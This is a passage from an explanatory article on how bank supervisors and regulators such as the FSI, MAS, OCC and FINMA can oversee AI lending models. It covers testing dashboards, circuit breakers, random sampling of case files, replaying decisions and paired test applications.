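An organisation can test a dashboard design before adopting it. It could give 60 managers an old monthly report with a planted problem, such as a rising error rate among self-employed applicants. Half would see traffic lights and half a table of rates by group. If 10 of the 30 managers with traffic lights found the problem, compared with 25 of the 30 with the table, the traffic lights would be a poor choice for the front page. As with seeded loan files, some of the reports should contain no problem.

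### More freedom in return for monitoring

Monitoring becomes more important if regulators accept models that banks can't fully explain. The FSI points out the irony that, under existing guidelines, explanations matter most for the models that are hardest to explain, because riskier models require more scrutiny and complexity makes a model riskier.

The FSI suggests that regulators could allow a complex model if it falls only slightly short of the standard for explanations and clearly outperforms simpler ones. The bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring, more human oversight and circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions. Where banks use complex models to calculate how much capital they must hold, regulators could restrict those models to certain kinds of loan or set a stricter minimum for the calculated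 amount. The FSI also suggests that regulators could ask banks to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in various scenarios.

The argument for this is that banning a much better model also does harm, such as allowing bad loans that the model would have prevented. But a circuit breaker's reliability depends on the measure that triggers it. Defaults can take up to two years to appear, so a circuit breaker for a lending model has to react to earlier signs, such as a sudden change in inputs or approval rates, which show that something has changed but not that the model is wrong. Before granting an exception, a regulator could ask the bank to run the circuit breaker on past data and list the days on which it would have stopped the model.

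Some officials now put less faith in having a person approve each output. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important. This makes sense if a bank's underwriters spend only four seconds on each file. But an executive who is accountable for a million decisions knows them mainly through reports, so the quality of those reports matters even more.

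On 7 October, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The expectations for oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those for controls throughout a system's life apply from October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). In the draft, these controls included explainability, human oversight, testing and monitoring (press release carried by Mondo Visione). Banks in Singapore must therefore define who is responsible a year before they need the full set of controls. This order can work if the people responsible use that year to decide what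 information they need to see.

In the United States, the OCC advises examiners to give more weight to an AI system's possible consequences than to its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC's framework suggests internal reports could list important uses of AI, the people accountable for them, significant changes, incidents, exceptions to controls and compensation for customers. Adding these to a page of rates lets a committee ask a named person about a specific change. An ordinary credit scorecard falls under SR 26-2 instead. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises SR 26-2 for not specifying what replaces the old expectations.

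### What a supervisor can ask for instead

A supervisor who looks only at the bank's dashboard relies on the bank's choice of units, groups and thresholds. To avoid this, the supervisor can ask for the raw decision records and recalculate the rates. If the records show 9,600 refusals but the bank sent 10,000 refusal letters, the supervisor should look for the missing 400 records before calculating anything.

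Supervisors should also draw their own samples. The bank could first send a hash of its complete list of case numbers, and the supervisor would then choose cases at random. Because the hash would reveal any later change to the list, the bank couldn't drop awkward cases after learning which ones the supervisor wanted. The sample doesn't have to be huge. If 1% of the files have a particular fault, 299 random files give a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty file, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. For the same chance of finding a fault that affects one file in 1,000, the supervisor would need about 3,000 files.

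The same arithmetic applies to replay. If the supervisor reruns 299 random decisions on the stored model and every score matches the original, it is unlikely that 1% or more of the bank's scores can't be reproduced.

Supervisors can learn things from test cases that they can't learn from past decisions. Suppose a supervisor copies 200 real loan applications, changing only the neighbourhood in each copy. If the model approves 120 originals and 120 copies, the change could still have turned 15 approvals into declines and 15 declines into approvals. The supervisor should therefore compare each pair. FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator, has taken a broadly similar approach. According to the FSI, where banks had to justify decisions to clients, employees or others, FINMA looked more closely at what drove an AI system's results and how the system behaved under different conditions.

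A bank may be unable to provide all of this for a model it buys from a vendor. The FSI cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models. Japan's guidelines allow a bank to check a vendor's model using the best information available, while the United Arab Emirates' guidelines treat a model that the bank doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. The stricter rule gives vendors a strong reason to cooperate, but read literally it could rule out almost every large language model, because even the developers don't fully understand them. A bank can still run test cases on a vendor's model, since these need only the model's answers, but they can't show why the model gave those answers.

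Supervisors also need staff who can do this work, and the FSI warns that training them will not be trivial. A computer can replay 299 decisions in minutes, but reading the files at 20 minutes each takes about 100 hours. A supervisor with a small team could recalculate the rates and replay decisions at every large bank, then limit file reading to cases where the results look odd and a few files chosen at random from the other banks.
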